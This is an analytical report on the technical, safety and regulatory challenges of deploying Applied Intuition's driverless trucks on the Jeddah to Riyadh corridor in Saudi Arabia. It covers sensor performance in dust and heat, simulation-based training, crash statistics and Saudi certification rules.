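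After a serious fault, a self-driving truck usually pulls onto the hard shoulder, which Isuzu has tested on a Japanese expressway. Where there is no shoulder, or only soft sand beside the road, the truck may have to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. Stopping there protects the truck from its own fault but leaves a large obstacle in the way of other traffic. Maps for a Saudi corridor would need to show where a 20 m vehicle can safely leave the road.

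Remote assistance can begin once the truck has stopped. Staff in the control centre send the truck guidance but don't steer it, because mobile networks delay the camera images. With a half-second delay, a truck travelling at 80 km/h moves 11 m before staff see the image.

Applied Intuition has come closest to describing remote assistance in a post about its work with the mining equipment maker Komatsu. Applied Intuition (2025) promised remote operators "actionable alerts" about driverless vehicles, and said that the vehicles would keep working if they lost their network connection or satellite signal. It also said that the Isuzu truck already used the same onboard approach. The post doesn't give the number of vehicles per operator, which would largely determine how much labour the system saves.

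Some problems need a person on site to change a tyre or tow the truck. If recovery crews were based only in Jeddah and Riyadh, a crew driving at 80 km/h would take nearly six hours to reach a truck that broke down halfway, so a working network would need crews along the route.

### How the software improves

Suppose the Jeddah truck noticed the broken-down car late and its safety driver had to brake. Engineers would want to find out why, correct the software and get the fix to every other truck. In the Saudi announcement, Applied Intuition says that data from each trip goes back to the company, where engineers recreate real situations in simulation, test improvements and send updated models to the trucks.

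The first step is selecting useful recordings, because nearly all highway driving is uneventful. A late reaction to a stopped car may take up ten seconds of a twelve-hour recording. Applied Intuition's *AI for Mining Massive Autonomy Datasets* (2025) presents Data Explorer, a tool that uses AI to search fleet recordings. In a job advert, the company describes a system that identifies a model's weaknesses and automatically finds data to address them. If a model reacted late to stopped cars, the system might collect every recording of a stationary vehicle in a live lane.

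There may be only a few recordings, so engineers produce more in simulation. *How Applied Intuition Brings World Foundation Models from Research to Reality* (El Assad and Sholingar, 2026) explains how the company turns one recording into many. Its software first extracts the road layout and the movements of everything on the road. Engineers can then change the events, for instance by making another vehicle cut in front. Finally, an AI model from Nvidia generates new camera images of the scene in haze, at night or in snow.

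This method avoids drawbacks of older ones. Conventional computer graphics give precise control but take a lot of manual work to look real. Reconstructions from recordings look real but cover only roads the fleet has already driven. The new method's model can, however, invent objects or leave out ones that should be there. El Assad and Sholingar check for both errors automatically. They also had to retrain the model because it produced distorted views for camera layouts that were new to it. Their haze examples are camera images, so they don't show how lidar would perform in blowing sand.

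Simulated traffic also has to react like real traffic. If the truck brakes in a replayed recording, the van behind carries on exactly as it did in real life and may drive straight through it. In self-play, simulated drivers learn by trial and error among copies of themselves, so they do react, but they can develop habits that no human has. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, a paper from Applied Intuition and three universities, tried to correct this by rewarding human-like behaviour. At each moment, the reward is

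r = r_task + α log π_ref(a | s)

The first part rewards simulated drivers for reaching their goals without crashing. In the second, π_ref(a | s) is the probability that a human driver would take action a in situation s, as estimated by a model trained on recordings of real drivers. The simulated driver loses 0.7 points for an action that people take half the time and 4.6 points for one that they take 1% of the time. Both penalties are multiplied by α, which sets how much human-likeness counts. Training also penalises any wider difference between the simulated drivers' choices and the human ones.

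On a standard test, SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.766 for the best model that copied humans directly. It ran more than nine times as fast as the copying model, which matters when engineers want to simulate millions of kilometres. In a company post about the method, Chang and Rangesh (2026) listed better handling of trucks as future work. Saudi Arabia would probably also need recordings of its own drivers, because the method reproduces the habits of the drivers it learned from, and the paper used Waymo's recordings of American roads.

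The driving software can learn in the same two ways, by imitation or by self-play. In imitation learning it copies human drivers, which works well for common situations. But recordings contain only what the human did, so the software never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Torc's *Beyond Imitation Learning* reports that a model trained by imitation stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while one trained by self-play continued to improve. Torc sells a self-play system, but other researchers have also had good results with the method. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes a driving model trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated travel, a distance that would take a truck driving 450 km a day almost 10,000 years.

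*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from Applied Intuition, used self-play to train a driving model on maps of real roads filled with parked vehicles, crashed cars, roadworks and people crossing in the wrong place. The model learned from scratch, without human examples. On a standard benchmark of simulated city driving, it scored 94.19 out of 100, slightly above the previous best of 93.8. It scored 99.02 for avoiding collisions that were its own fault, so it still caused one in about 1% of the test scenarios. This is a strong result for research, but it is far from good enough for a loaded truck.

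The simulator also limits what the result can show about trucks. It gives the model the exact positions of nearby vehicles, so the model never has to find them in a blurred image. It represents trucks with a bicycle model, plus the sideways forces on the tyres. A standard bicycle model treats a vehicle as a single rigid body, although an articulated truck is two bodies joined by a hinge. The model also receives information about other road users only within 50 m. By the stopping formula, a loaded truck with that view could travel at no more than about 67 km/h and still make an emergency stop for a stationary car. With gentler braking, the limit falls to 52 km/h. SDS on the Isuzu trucks may well use a much longer view, and the Saudi announcement doesn't mention TerraZero. But the company's best published results on learned driving are for a different problem from driving trucks on the Jeddah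 highway.

Simulation alone is not enough. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), a research paper on interpreting end-to-end driving models, calls the gap between simulated and real driving "still a foundational problem". Chang and Rangesh, however, want to validate driving products entirely in simulation. Before releasing a correction for stopped cars, engineers at least need to test that it has not made the truck brake for shadows or bridges. A regulator might also ask for proof of safety, which is a larger task. Applied Intuition appears to be still working on that, as it advertised in 2026 for an engineer to develop safety concepts and requirements for its Level 4 SDS products.

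The company installs the updates remotely through Vehicle OS. Peter Ludwig, the company's co-founder, told Sourcery's *1st Look Inside Applied Intuition's $15B Physical AI Garage* that a manufacturer should simplify a vehicle's computer architecture before adding autonomy. This could slow the Saudi plan if the truck maker has not yet simplified its trucks' architecture. Remote updates also create a security risk. Al Majalla warns that a large breach of the network could disable the whole fleet.

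### What Humain's computers could do

The truck's onboard computers do the driving, so a data centre in Riyadh could not help it brake for a car. Humain's computing would be more useful for storing recordings, running simulations and training new models. If 2,000 trucks each uploaded 100 gigabytes of recordings a day, they would produce 73 petabytes, or 73 million gigabytes, in a year.

The arrangement would be technically possible. Applied Intuition's development tools can run in a customer's own data centre, even one with no outside connection, according to its *Tools for Vehicle Intelligence*. Humain plans up to 500 megawatts of AI data centres, with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in the first phase, according to SceneNow's *Humain & Nvidia Partner on Saudi AI Infrastructure* (2026). Wu and colleagues trained their city driving model on 16 older Nvidia chips. Training on camera images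 takes far more computing, but the truck programme could probably manage with a small share of what Humain plans to build.

Applied Intuition has not described such a role. In its account of the deal, the trucks' data goes to its own infrastructure. Humain's separate agreement with Nvidia comes closer, since it covers both data centres and autonomous transport. SDS can run on Nvidia's DRIVE computers, but that has more to do with the computers in the trucks than with those in Humain's data centres.

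Humain's future supply of chips is also uncertain. Saudi Arabia lacks the American export status that lets the Emirati company G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, according to Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026). Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Fortune that both companies want to use outside capital and a possible American majority stake to stay within the American AI ecosystem. If Humain ran short of chips, the truck programme could still use Applied Intuition's computing.

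### What SDS has done so far

Applied Intuition cites its work in mines as evidence that SDS can handle Saudi conditions, since mines are also hot, dusty and remote. Its partnership with Komatsu began in September 2025 and was its first with a major mining customer. At the time, the two firms planned to develop a shared platform for Komatsu's next generation of equipment, according to Global Mining Review's *Komatsu and Applied Intuition announce transformational collaboration to accelerate mining innovation*. By August 2026, Applied Intuition had written that its systems "are being used in mining", but it didn't give the number of vehicles or sites.

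Komatsu's long record with autonomous trucks should not be credited to SDS. Komatsu first put them to work in an Australian iron ore mine in 2008, nine years before Applied Intuition was founded, and has since supplied 300 to Rio Tinto's mines in Australia, according to Mining Magazine's *Komatsu turns to Silicon Valley to accelerate automation*.

The quarry project is smaller. In April 2026 Applied Intuition (2026) announced that it would automate trucks for the building materials company Heidelberg Materials, starting at Clarence Sands in Australia. It designed the system to be affordable for sites with as few as two 40-ton trucks, and the partners will extend it to other Australian quarries if the first deployment succeeds. The project is useful evidence that the company can adapt SDS to a new site without much local infrastructure.

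Neither project is strong evidence of how well the system would work on public highways. The operator of a mine or quarry controls who enters, can train everyone on site and can close a road when something goes wrong. Speeds are also lower. At 30 km/h, a firm stop takes about 20 m by the same formula, less than a fifth of the distance at 80 km/h, so the sensors don't need to detect obstacles from nearly as far away.

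Applied Intuition's programme with Isuzu is the best evidence for the Saudi plan. The companies became partners in August 2024 and have run autonomous trucks on public roads in Japan since 2025, with a safety driver aboard. In March 2026 they announced that second-generation trucks would carry commercial cargo every day on a 450 km route between Tochigi and Aichi prefectures. The route includes toll gates, traffic lights and pedestrians as well as expressway, so in some respects it is harder than a desert highway between two yards.

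The announcement does not include the number of trucks, the distance they had driven or how often safety drivers had taken over. Without the takeover rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the system drives the route almost unaided or needs help every few kilometres. The trucks in Isuzu's slides are also shorter than a semi-truck and have no trailer joint.

Isuzu may also be counting on roadside equipment. In a government-backed project on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, it and three other truck makers have tested roadside sensors and transmitters that help trucks merge and warn them of hazards ahead. Toyota Tsusho's *レベル4自動運転トラックの社会実装に向けた実証開始* (2025) announced the final round of those trials in October 2025. 三澤 states in slides that heavy trucks need this support because they take so long to speed up and slow down. Applied Intuition's trucks have used the same expressway, but the company emphasises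 onboard intelligence and doesn't mention roadside equipment in its Saudi plan. If heavy trucks do need roadside support, the plan will require equipment along hundreds of kilometres of desert highway.

Isuzu aims to launch a Level 4 truck by 31 March 2028. Even if Isuzu meets that date, Applied Intuition will have only 21 to 33 months to put thousands of trucks on Saudi roads, depending on whether "by 2030" means the start or end of that year.

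## Safety in heat, dust and ordinary traffic

Before Humain and Applied Intuition can remove the safety driver, they need evidence that the system can handle whatever the driver would have handled. On the road from Jeddah to Riyadh, that includes dust storms, air temperatures near 50°C, sand on the road, camels, and cars travelling well above the speed limit. They also need evidence that serious crashes will be rare, which requires driving a very long distance. In its announcement, Applied Intuition acknowledges the extreme heat and blowing sand but gives no safety figures.

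### What dust does to the sensors

Airborne dust scatters a lidar's laser light, so less of it reaches a stopped car ahead and returns. Some light also reflects off the dust back to the sensor, so the software may mistake the cloud for a solid obstacle and brake hard unnecessarily.

*Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements of both effects in a garage. The researchers parked a car 16 m and a truck 40 m from two lidars, then released clouds of flour, cement or calcium carbonate, including one 6 m from the sensor. The lidar could still detect both vehicles through thin dust. Dense dust hid them completely, and light reflected off the cloud dazzled the sensor. The paper doesn't relate the density of the clouds to visibility on a road, so the results don't translate directly into a limit for a Saudi storm.

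A rough calculation gives some idea of one. The share of laser light that survives the trip to an object at distance R and back is

e^(−2αR)

where α describes how thick the dust is, and is about 3 divided by the visibility in metres. A loaded truck at 80 km/h needs to detect a stopped car about 190 m away if it is to brake gently. With visibility of 1,000 m, the usual threshold for a dust storm, 32% of the light survives a trip of that length. At 500 m the share is 10%, and at 200 m it is only 0.3%. The formula assumes evenly spread dust that affects laser light and daylight equally, so it shows how quickly the signal fades but not the range of any particular lidar.

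Software can remove some of the false obstacles that dust creates. *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* describes an algorithm that rejects lidar returns from dust by checking them against radar. *Design of Dust-Filtering Algorithms for LiDAR Sensors Using Intensity and Range Information* describes another method, which relies on dust returns being weak. However, a strip of black tyre also returns little light, so a filter strong enough to clear the dust could delete an object the truck needs to avoid. Filtering also cannot recover light that dust blocked before it reached the sensor.

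Radar works much better in dust because its waves are far longer than the grains and pass through with little loss. At the frequencies most vehicles use, the waves are about 4 mm long, several hundred times the size of the fine dust in mines, according to *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence*, a review of sensing in surface mining. Windblown sand is coarser, but a 0.2 mm grain is still only a twentieth of the wavelength. The review also reports that radar's detection range stayed stable in long field trials with lidar and radar side by side on working haul trucks.

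Radar is optional in SDS. It can't read lane markings or easily recognise a stopped car, so a truck relying mainly on radar would have to drive much more slowly, even if the radar worked perfectly.

Dust that settles on the equipment is a separate problem. Laser light passes through the lidar's window twice, so a dirty window that lets through 70% of the light leaves 49% of the signal. For an object wider than the beam, this cuts the range by about 30%, for example from 270 m to 190 m. *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation* describes tests of the effects of such dirt and of ways to clean it off. Dust that gets inside a camera is harder to remove and can leave fixed dark spots in the picture, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The paper also lists salt and humidity as causes of damaged seals, and trucks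 based near Jeddah's coast would face both.

There is little public evidence on how autonomous vehicles perform in real dust storms. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, a 2021 survey, found hardly any testing in sandstorms. The mining trials have since added some evidence, but from slow vehicles at closed sites. Test chambers are a poor substitute because, as *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* explains, artificial weather often differs from real weather in extent and variation. The most useful evidence would be detection distances the companies measured on a Saudi highway, with visibility recorded at the same time.

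### Heat

A computer sheds heat more slowly when the outside air is hot. If its chips must stay below 100°C, they can be at most 75 degrees hotter than the air on a 25°C day but only 50 degrees hotter on a 50°C day, so the same cooling system removes a third less heat. Many chips slow down automatically when they overheat. If that added 0.2 seconds to the system's reaction, a truck at 80 km/h would travel another 4.4 m before braking. A complete shutdown would be far more dangerous, so the backup computer needs cooling that keeps working if the main computer's cooling fails.

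Heat also makes camera images noisier, and hot air above the road blurs distant objects. Both effects are worst for objects that look small, such as a stopped car 200 m away. Engineers can measure these effects in a heated chamber, but they also need to test the whole truck after hours in direct sun.

*Road traffic injuries and road safety efforts in Saudi Arabia* (Sheerah, Aldossari and colleagues, 2026) lists extreme heat as a contributor to tyre failure. Underinflated tyres pose the greatest risk because they flex more, heat up and can come apart. A driverless truck has no driver who might hear or feel a tyre fail, so it needs pressure and temperature sensors on its wheels, including those of the trailer, which may belong to another company.

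### Sand, camels and other drivers

Wind can cover lane markings with sand or build a drift across a lane. The truck then has to rely more on its map and motion sensors to stay in its lane, and must slow down because sand reduces grip. Lidar can measure the height of a drift but not how soft it is, so stopping is usually safest unless the next lane is clear.

Stray animals caused 426 crashes, five deaths and 26 injuries in 2025, according to Arab News' *Stray animals cause 426 accidents, 5 deaths in 2025* (2026). The kingdom has 51 camel crossings and 3,056 km of fenced road. The fenced road is only about 4% of the 73,000 km outside cities, though the busiest highways are the most likely to have fences. Recordings from Japanese expressways will contain few camels, so engineers will need Saudi recordings or simulated animals to test how early the system detects a camel at night.

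Stopped vehicles are a more common hazard. They accounted for 3.7% of crashes in 2025, according to Okaz. *The Dilemma of Road Safety in the Eastern Province of Saudi Arabia* (Jamal, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) reports that parked vehicles accounted for around 3% of crashes that killed or injured someone between 2009 and 2016.

A truck that changes lanes to avoid a stopped car also has to allow for fast traffic behind it. *Evidence-based roadside clear-zone design for mitigating run-off-road and rollover crashes* (Alamoudi and Alarifi, 2026) covers 127 Saudi crashes from 2020 to 2022, nearly all with several deaths. The speed that 85% of drivers stayed at or below averaged 119 km/h across the crash sites, against an average limit of 100 km/h, and reached 180 km/h at one site. Traffic may be slower on roads without such severe crashes.

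If a lane change takes eight seconds, a truck at 80 km/h needs about 90 m of clear road behind it when the next car is doing 119 km/h, and about 220 m when the car is doing 180 km/h. A test programme that used only cars obeying the speed limit would miss the need for the longer gap.

### Whether to stop in a dust storm

When a dust storm reduces what the sensors can detect, the truck has to slow down enough to stop within the distance it can still see. With the same delays and 20 m margin as in the 190 m figure, and gentle braking to suit a sandy surface, the limits are:

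| Distance at which the truck detects a stopped car | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 190 m | 80 km/h |
| 100 m | 52 km/h |
| 50 m | 28 km/h |

A truck driving at 28 km/h is less likely to hit something ahead, but it endangers traffic behind. Stopping in the lane is more dangerous still, because a car at 119 km/h needs about 110 m to stop on a dry road. With 100 m of visibility, its driver couldn't avoid a stationary truck by braking alone.

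It is usually best for trucks to leave the road before a dust storm arrives. When forecasters expect dust, the control centre can hold trucks at the yards and direct those already travelling to the nearest rest area. If a storm still catches a truck, it should drive slowly to a place where it can stop well clear of traffic. At the crash sites Alamoudi and Alarifi studied, the unobstructed strip beside the lane averaged 9.6 m wide, but at a quarter of them it was less than 4.8 m. A truck about 2.5 m wide would fit in a strip of either width, but it would be much closer to passing cars in the narrower one.

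A storm affects many trucks at once. If it stopped 200 of them, they would take up 4 km of shoulder when parked nose to tail. If each then needed two minutes of remote assistance, ten staff would take 40 minutes to help them all. Waymo's driverless taxis caused a similar backlog in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights. So many cars sent staff requests for confirmation at the same time that some blocked junctions while they waited.

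A narrow operational design domain avoids many of these situations but reduces working hours. Suppose dust closed a route for six hours on 30 days a year. A truck that would otherwise work 20 hours a day would lose at most 180 of its 7,300 yearly hours, or 2.5%. It would lose far more hours if darkness were excluded, because it could then work only about 12 hours a day, not much more than a truck with a human driver. The companies could start only in daylight and clear weather, but the financial case depends on expanding to nights, when camels and unlit vehicles are hardest to detect.

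### Saudi road deaths and the role of trucks

Deaths on Saudi roads fell from 8,632 in 2016 to 4,438 in 2025, according to Arab News' *Kingdom sees 60% drop in road deaths since 2016* (2026). That is a drop of 49%, and the 60% in the headline appears to refer to deaths per head of population, which fell faster because the population grew.

Most of the drop in road deaths came before 2022, and the total has barely changed since. Gulf News' *4,423 fatalities registered last year against 7,486 in 2014* reported 4,555 deaths in 2022 and 4,423 in 2023. Akhbaar24 reported that deaths rose by 2.9% in 2025, when there were also 17,800 serious crashes.

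The share of deaths involving trucks is harder to establish. GASTAT's *Methodology and Quality Report for Road Transport Statistics* (2025) lists indicators for deaths, injuries and serious crashes, but none by type of vehicle. In the neighbouring United Arab Emirates, heavy freight vehicles caused 325 crashes in 2025, according to Gulf Today's *Light vehicles top road accidents in UAE in 2025* (2026). That was about 5% of all crashes, but trucks probably account for a larger share of deaths because of their weight.

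American figures give a better estimate. Crashes involving large trucks killed 5,340 people in the United States in 2024, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks*. That was about 14% of the year's 39,254 road deaths, a total reported in CCJ's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*. The overall road death rate that year was about 11.5 per 100,000 people in the United States and 12.1 in Saudi Arabia, according to the Saudi Gazette for the Saudi figure. If the American share applied in Saudi Arabia, trucks would be involved in roughly 600 road deaths a year there.

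Humain's fleet could prevent only a small share of deaths in truck crashes. Even 9,000 trucks would be less than 3% of the kingdom's 313,000 heavy vehicles. If they replaced average trucks and never had a fatal crash, they would save about 17 lives a year, or 35 if each drove twice as far as an ordinary truck. The larger safety question is therefore whether the trucks would cause additional deaths while the system is new.

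### Would removing human error remove crashes?

Al Majalla suggests that driverless trucks could reduce accidents "by eliminating human error", and the official crash causes seem to support this. Okaz reports that failure to keep a safe distance caused 29.2% of crashes in 2025 and sudden swerving another 27.9%. In the Eastern Province, sleeping drivers caused 6.2% of the crashes that Jamal and colleagues studied, and the odds that such a crash was fatal were almost three times as high. A driverless truck has no driver to fall asleep, and engineers can program it to keep a safe distance.

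But people in other vehicles make many of those errors. *Analysis of truck occupant injury severities in fatal crashes involving trucks* describes an earlier study in which other road users were mainly responsible for 83% of fatal crashes between a truck and one other vehicle. An autonomous truck could avoid some of these crashes by braking early for a car that cuts in, but it could do little about a speeding car that hits its trailer from behind.

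Other road users' behaviour also affects how deadly a crash is. IIHS found that 62% of the people killed in American large-truck crashes in 2024 were in passenger vehicles. Sheerah and colleagues cite observations of 1,700 drivers in Riyadh, of whom 14% were using a phone and only 34% wore a seat belt.

Automation also introduces its own errors, and every vehicle with the same software can repeat them. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its robotaxi software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, breaking a rule that any competent human driver knows. People also remain responsible for maintaining the trucks, loading them and deciding when the weather is too bad to drive.

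The best crash data from driverless vehicles is nevertheless encouraging. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that, over 91 million km without a driver, the company's robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on similar streets. By September 2025 the distance had reached about 204 million km, and Waymo put the reduction at 91%. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it must report its crashes to the American regulator, so outsiders can check much of the underlying data.

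These results show that a driverless system can be much safer than people in ordinary traffic, but they apply only partly to heavy trucks. One of the largest gains was at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes, and trucks on divided highways rarely encounter intersections. The cars drove mainly on city streets, where they needed far less distance to stop than a heavy truck on a highway. They also had no trailers and didn't drive in Saudi dust. Constant attention is the advantage most likely to transfer, and it should help on a dull twelve-hour drive.

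It will also become harder for autonomous trucks to be safer than human-driven ones. Saudi rules for heavy goods vehicles include speed limiters, electronic logging and driver-assistance systems, according to Sheerah and colleagues. These can prevent some of the same crashes as automation without removing the driver. A fair test would compare Humain's trucks with new trucks that have automatic emergency braking, driven by rested people on the same roads.

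### The safety case

A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that the truck is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a specific claim, such as "this truck can run without a driver between the Taif and Riyadh yards at up to 80 km/h when visibility exceeds 1,000 m". Engineers then divide the claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
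|---|---|---|
| The truck detects a stopped car in time | Track tests and highway recordings, by day and night | Every test used a clean sensor |
| It stops safely after any single failure | Engineers disable brakes, steering, power and computers in turn | Heat disables the main and backup computers together |
| It stays within its weather limits | Trials in real dust with measured visibility | Dust thickens faster than the truck can leave the road |
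| Staff can support the whole fleet | Drills with many trucks stopped at once | A storm exceeds the number in the drill |

The last column matters because a company can easily collect evidence that supports its product. Reviewers who don't answer to the launch team should look for gaps and have the power to delay removing the safety driver. The company also has to update the argument when it changes the software, the truck or the route. A safety case for Japanese roads would be a useful starting point for Saudi Arabia, but many of its claims would need new evidence.

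Takeovers by safety drivers provide some of that evidence. After each one, engineers can simulate what the truck would have done without help. Takeovers that only saved time need not delay driverless operation, but if one prevented a collision, engineers have to correct the cause and check that the correction works in similar situations before removing the driver.

### How many kilometres would prove it?

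Driving enough kilometres without a fatal crash would be the most direct proof of safety. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of having none in n kilometres is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n kilometres without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about

3/n

Large trucks in the United States cover roughly 500 billion km a year and are involved in about 5,000 deaths, so one fatal crash per 100 million km is a realistic illustrative rate for human truck drivers. At that rate, a developer would need 300 million km without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its driverless trucks are no worse.

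Suppose each truck drives 200,000 km a year, or about 550 km a day. Fifty trucks would cover 10 million km a year and 2,000 trucks would cover 400 million. A fatal crash along the way would increase the distance needed:

| Fatal crashes | Distance needed | With 50 trucks | With 2,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 million km | 30 years | 9 months |
| One | 474 million km | 47 years | 14 months |
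| Two | 630 million km | 63 years | 19 months |

The companies therefore can't prove this until the fleet is large and thousands of people have shared the road with it every day. If the trucks were five times as dangerous as human drivers, 2,000 of them would have about 20 fatal crashes a year. That risk is a strong reason to expand in steps.

The test is also hard for a good system to pass. Trucks with half the human rate of fatal crashes would have only a 22% chance of covering 300 million km without one. A single fatal crash would be weak evidence that the system was unsafe, but it might well stop the programme.

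Little of this evidence exists yet for driverless trucks. Aurora had completed 250,000 driverless miles, or about 400,000 km, by February 2026, according to Al Majalla. Even without a fatal crash, that distance would rule out only fatal crash rates above about 750 per 100 million km. Driving in Texas also can't establish how a different company's system would perform in Saudi dust, and a major software update makes earlier driving weaker evidence.

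A developer could assess safety sooner by counting serious crashes instead of deaths. Saudi Arabia had about four serious crashes for every road death in 2025. If the ratio were the same for trucks, a developer would need 75 million km without a serious crash to show that its rate was no worse. That would take 50 trucks seven and a half years, but 2,000 trucks could do it in about ten weeks. Hard braking and near misses are even more common, but a low number of them doesn't guarantee a low number of deaths.

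Simulation can fill some of the gap by concentrating on dangerous moments. Suppose a truck meets a stopped car in its lane once every 10,000 km. If engineers simulate 30,000 such encounters without a crash, the same rule puts the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 encounters. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one crash of this kind per 100 million km. A fleet would have to drive 300 million km to meet that many stopped cars.

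The result depends on whether the simulated encounters resemble real ones. Hadj-Bachir and colleagues built a dust model that agreed well with their garage tests, but they assumed evenly spread, spherical particles and left dust thrown up by tyres for later work. A system could pass every simulated test and still fail behind a real truck that had just run onto a sandy shoulder. Simulation also can't include hazards nobody has thought of, so real driving is needed to discover them and measure how often they occur.

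### Cyberattacks and faulty updates

The results of all these tests apply only if the trucks are running the software the company approved. An attacker who stole the keys that authenticate updates could install altered software across the fleet. Someone who broke into the control centre might send false instructions or order every truck to stop. Hundreds of trucks stopping in their lanes at once would endanger other drivers and hold up deliveries.

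A failure on this scale can happen without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A bad update to a truck could be harder to notice, because the truck might drive normally until it encountered a particular type of trailer or a dusty sunset.

The usual defences limit what any one person, computer or message can do. Trucks should accept only updates with a valid digital signature, and several people should have to approve each release. Engineers should separate the driving computers from those that connect to the internet. Each truck should check every remote instruction against its own sensors, so that a false message that the road is clear can't make it hit a car. A truck that loses its connection or receives conflicting instructions should be able to reach a safe place by itself.

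Satellite positioning needs similar protection because an attacker can jam it or broadcast false signals. Ships in the Gulf reported widespread interference during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. A truck can detect a false position by checking it against the map and readings from its other sensors.

Companies also release updates in stages, so that a fault reaches only a few vehicles at first. If Humain tried an update on 20 trucks for two days, the trucks would cover about 22,000 km. That would probably reveal a fault that appeared every few thousand kilometres, but not one that appeared every million. The full fleet of 2,000 would drive more than a million kilometres on its first day with the update, so the company would need to be able to restore the previous version within hours.

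## Saudi law on driverless trucks

By June 2026 Saudi Arabia had rules for most of what a driverless truck needs, from certification to liability after a crash. However, neither Humain nor Applied Intuition has announced a permit to run one there. For the truck on the road from Jeddah to Riyadh, the path to a first trip with an empty cab would look roughly like this:

| Step | Main rule | Authority |
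|---|---|---|
| Certify the type of truck | Technical Regulation for Autonomous Vehicles | Saudi Standards, Metrology and Quality Organization (SASO) |
| Import it | The same regulation, with an importer's declaration | SASO |
| Check the road | Saudi Highway Code, Volume 801 | Roads General Authority |
| Register the truck | Traffic Law | General Directorate of Traffic |
| Test with a safety driver | Regulatory sandbox | Transport General Authority (TGA) |
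| Run with nobody in the cab | TGA permit and the amended traffic rules | TGA and General Directorate of Traffic |

SASO's certificate requires a test on public roads, but companies need the TGA's authorisation to put an autonomous vehicle on a public road, even for a pilot, as Abbas (2025) explains in *Driving Into The Future*. A developer would therefore have to deal with both authorities at once.

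### Certifying the truck

SASO's *Technical Regulation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) appeared in the official gazette on 31 October 2025 and took effect within 180 days, by 29 April 2026. Suppliers had until 31 October 2026 to make vehicles already on the market comply.

The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 4 and 5. It expressly includes hub-to-hub vehicles, which run on a set route with a fixed start and end, a description that fits the Jeddah truck. An earlier version was less clear about semi-trucks. The customs codes that the Institute for Global Automotive Regulatory Research (2024) listed from it included goods vehicles but not heading 8701, the usual heading for tractor units. The current scope uses vehicle categories instead. Category N, for goods vehicles, should include tractors, but it doesn't include trailers.

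The manufacturer needs a "Type 1a" certificate, which is based on an examination of samples of the type. One certificate can therefore cover thousands of identical trucks, but the manufacturer must keep building them to the same type. It must also keep its declaration of conformity for ten years and recall trucks that turn out to be dangerous.

Humain could legally count as the manufacturer without building anything. An importer takes on all the manufacturer's duties if it puts a vehicle on the market under its own name, or modifies one in a way that affects its safety. Applied Intuition has shown a picture of a Humain-branded truck. A logo on a trailer may not be enough for the rule to apply, but it probably would apply if Humain sold trucks under its own name, or imported ordinary trucks and fitted SDS to them.

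The tests include several versions of the broken-down car. The truck has to stop for a stationary car in its lane, including one that comes into view only when the vehicle in front swerves around it. It must also follow a vehicle that brakes to a halt at 6 m/s² or more, and must not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a small branch. Assessors can test the truck with any permitted load. Approval can't rest on simulation alone, so the purely simulated validation that Chang and Rangesh hope for would not be enough in Saudi Arabia.

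One requirement may be difficult for a heavy truck. When a car cuts in front, the truck must avoid a crash if the time to collision is at least

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the truck's deceleration, ρ is a 0.1-second delay before emergency braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. For a difference of 60 km/h, SASO's limit is 1.64 seconds, which implies a deceleration of 6 m/s². The loaded Isuzu truck averaged about 5.5 m/s², so it would need 1.77 seconds, or about 2 m more road. The rule applies in all weather. On a sandy surface that allowed only 2 m/s², the truck would need 4.4 seconds. It could still comply by slowing down early where other vehicles are likely to merge, which reduces v.

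Passing these tests would be limited evidence of safety. The lane-keeping test, for instance, must last only five minutes, or less than 7 km at 80 km/h. SASO sets no maximum crash rate. The manufacturer chooses its own criteria and must show that the truck is at least as safe as comparable transport with human drivers. Much therefore depends on how well SASO's assessors examine the safety case and audit the company's safety management.

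The regulation lists conditions that a system must recognise, including rain, snow, fog and poor light, but not dust or sand. The list isn't exhaustive, and assessors could demand dust tests when the manufacturer defines the truck's operational design domain. A foreign manufacturer that prepared only for the listed conditions would be poorly equipped for the dust on the plateau east of Taif.

The regulation is more specific about the backup brakes a driverless truck needs, giving the example of service and parking brakes with separate energy stores, actuators and control logic. SASO also waives rules that serve no purpose in a truck with no one aboard, such as the requirement to protect the driver from the steering column, so a manufacturer could build a truck without a driver's seat.

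### Safety drivers and software updates

Two parts of the regulation fit poorly with how developers work, and the first affects safety drivers. A "dual-mode" truck, which has a driver's seat and can run manually or autonomously, may switch modes only at a complete standstill. This works for a hub-to-hub service, in which a person drives the truck into the yard, parks and gets out, but a safety driver may have to take over at 80 km/h.

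The regulation does provide for an operator on board, who can restart the system, ask it to stop safely or approve a manoeuvre while the truck is stationary, but these tasks don't include steering a moving truck. Read literally, the regulation reserves SASO's certificate for trucks that no longer need a safety driver, and testing with one belongs in the TGA's sandbox. To reach "thousands" of trucks with a person in every cab, Humain would need the TGA to allow a sandbox pilot far larger than any there so far, or SASO to interpret its rule more loosely.

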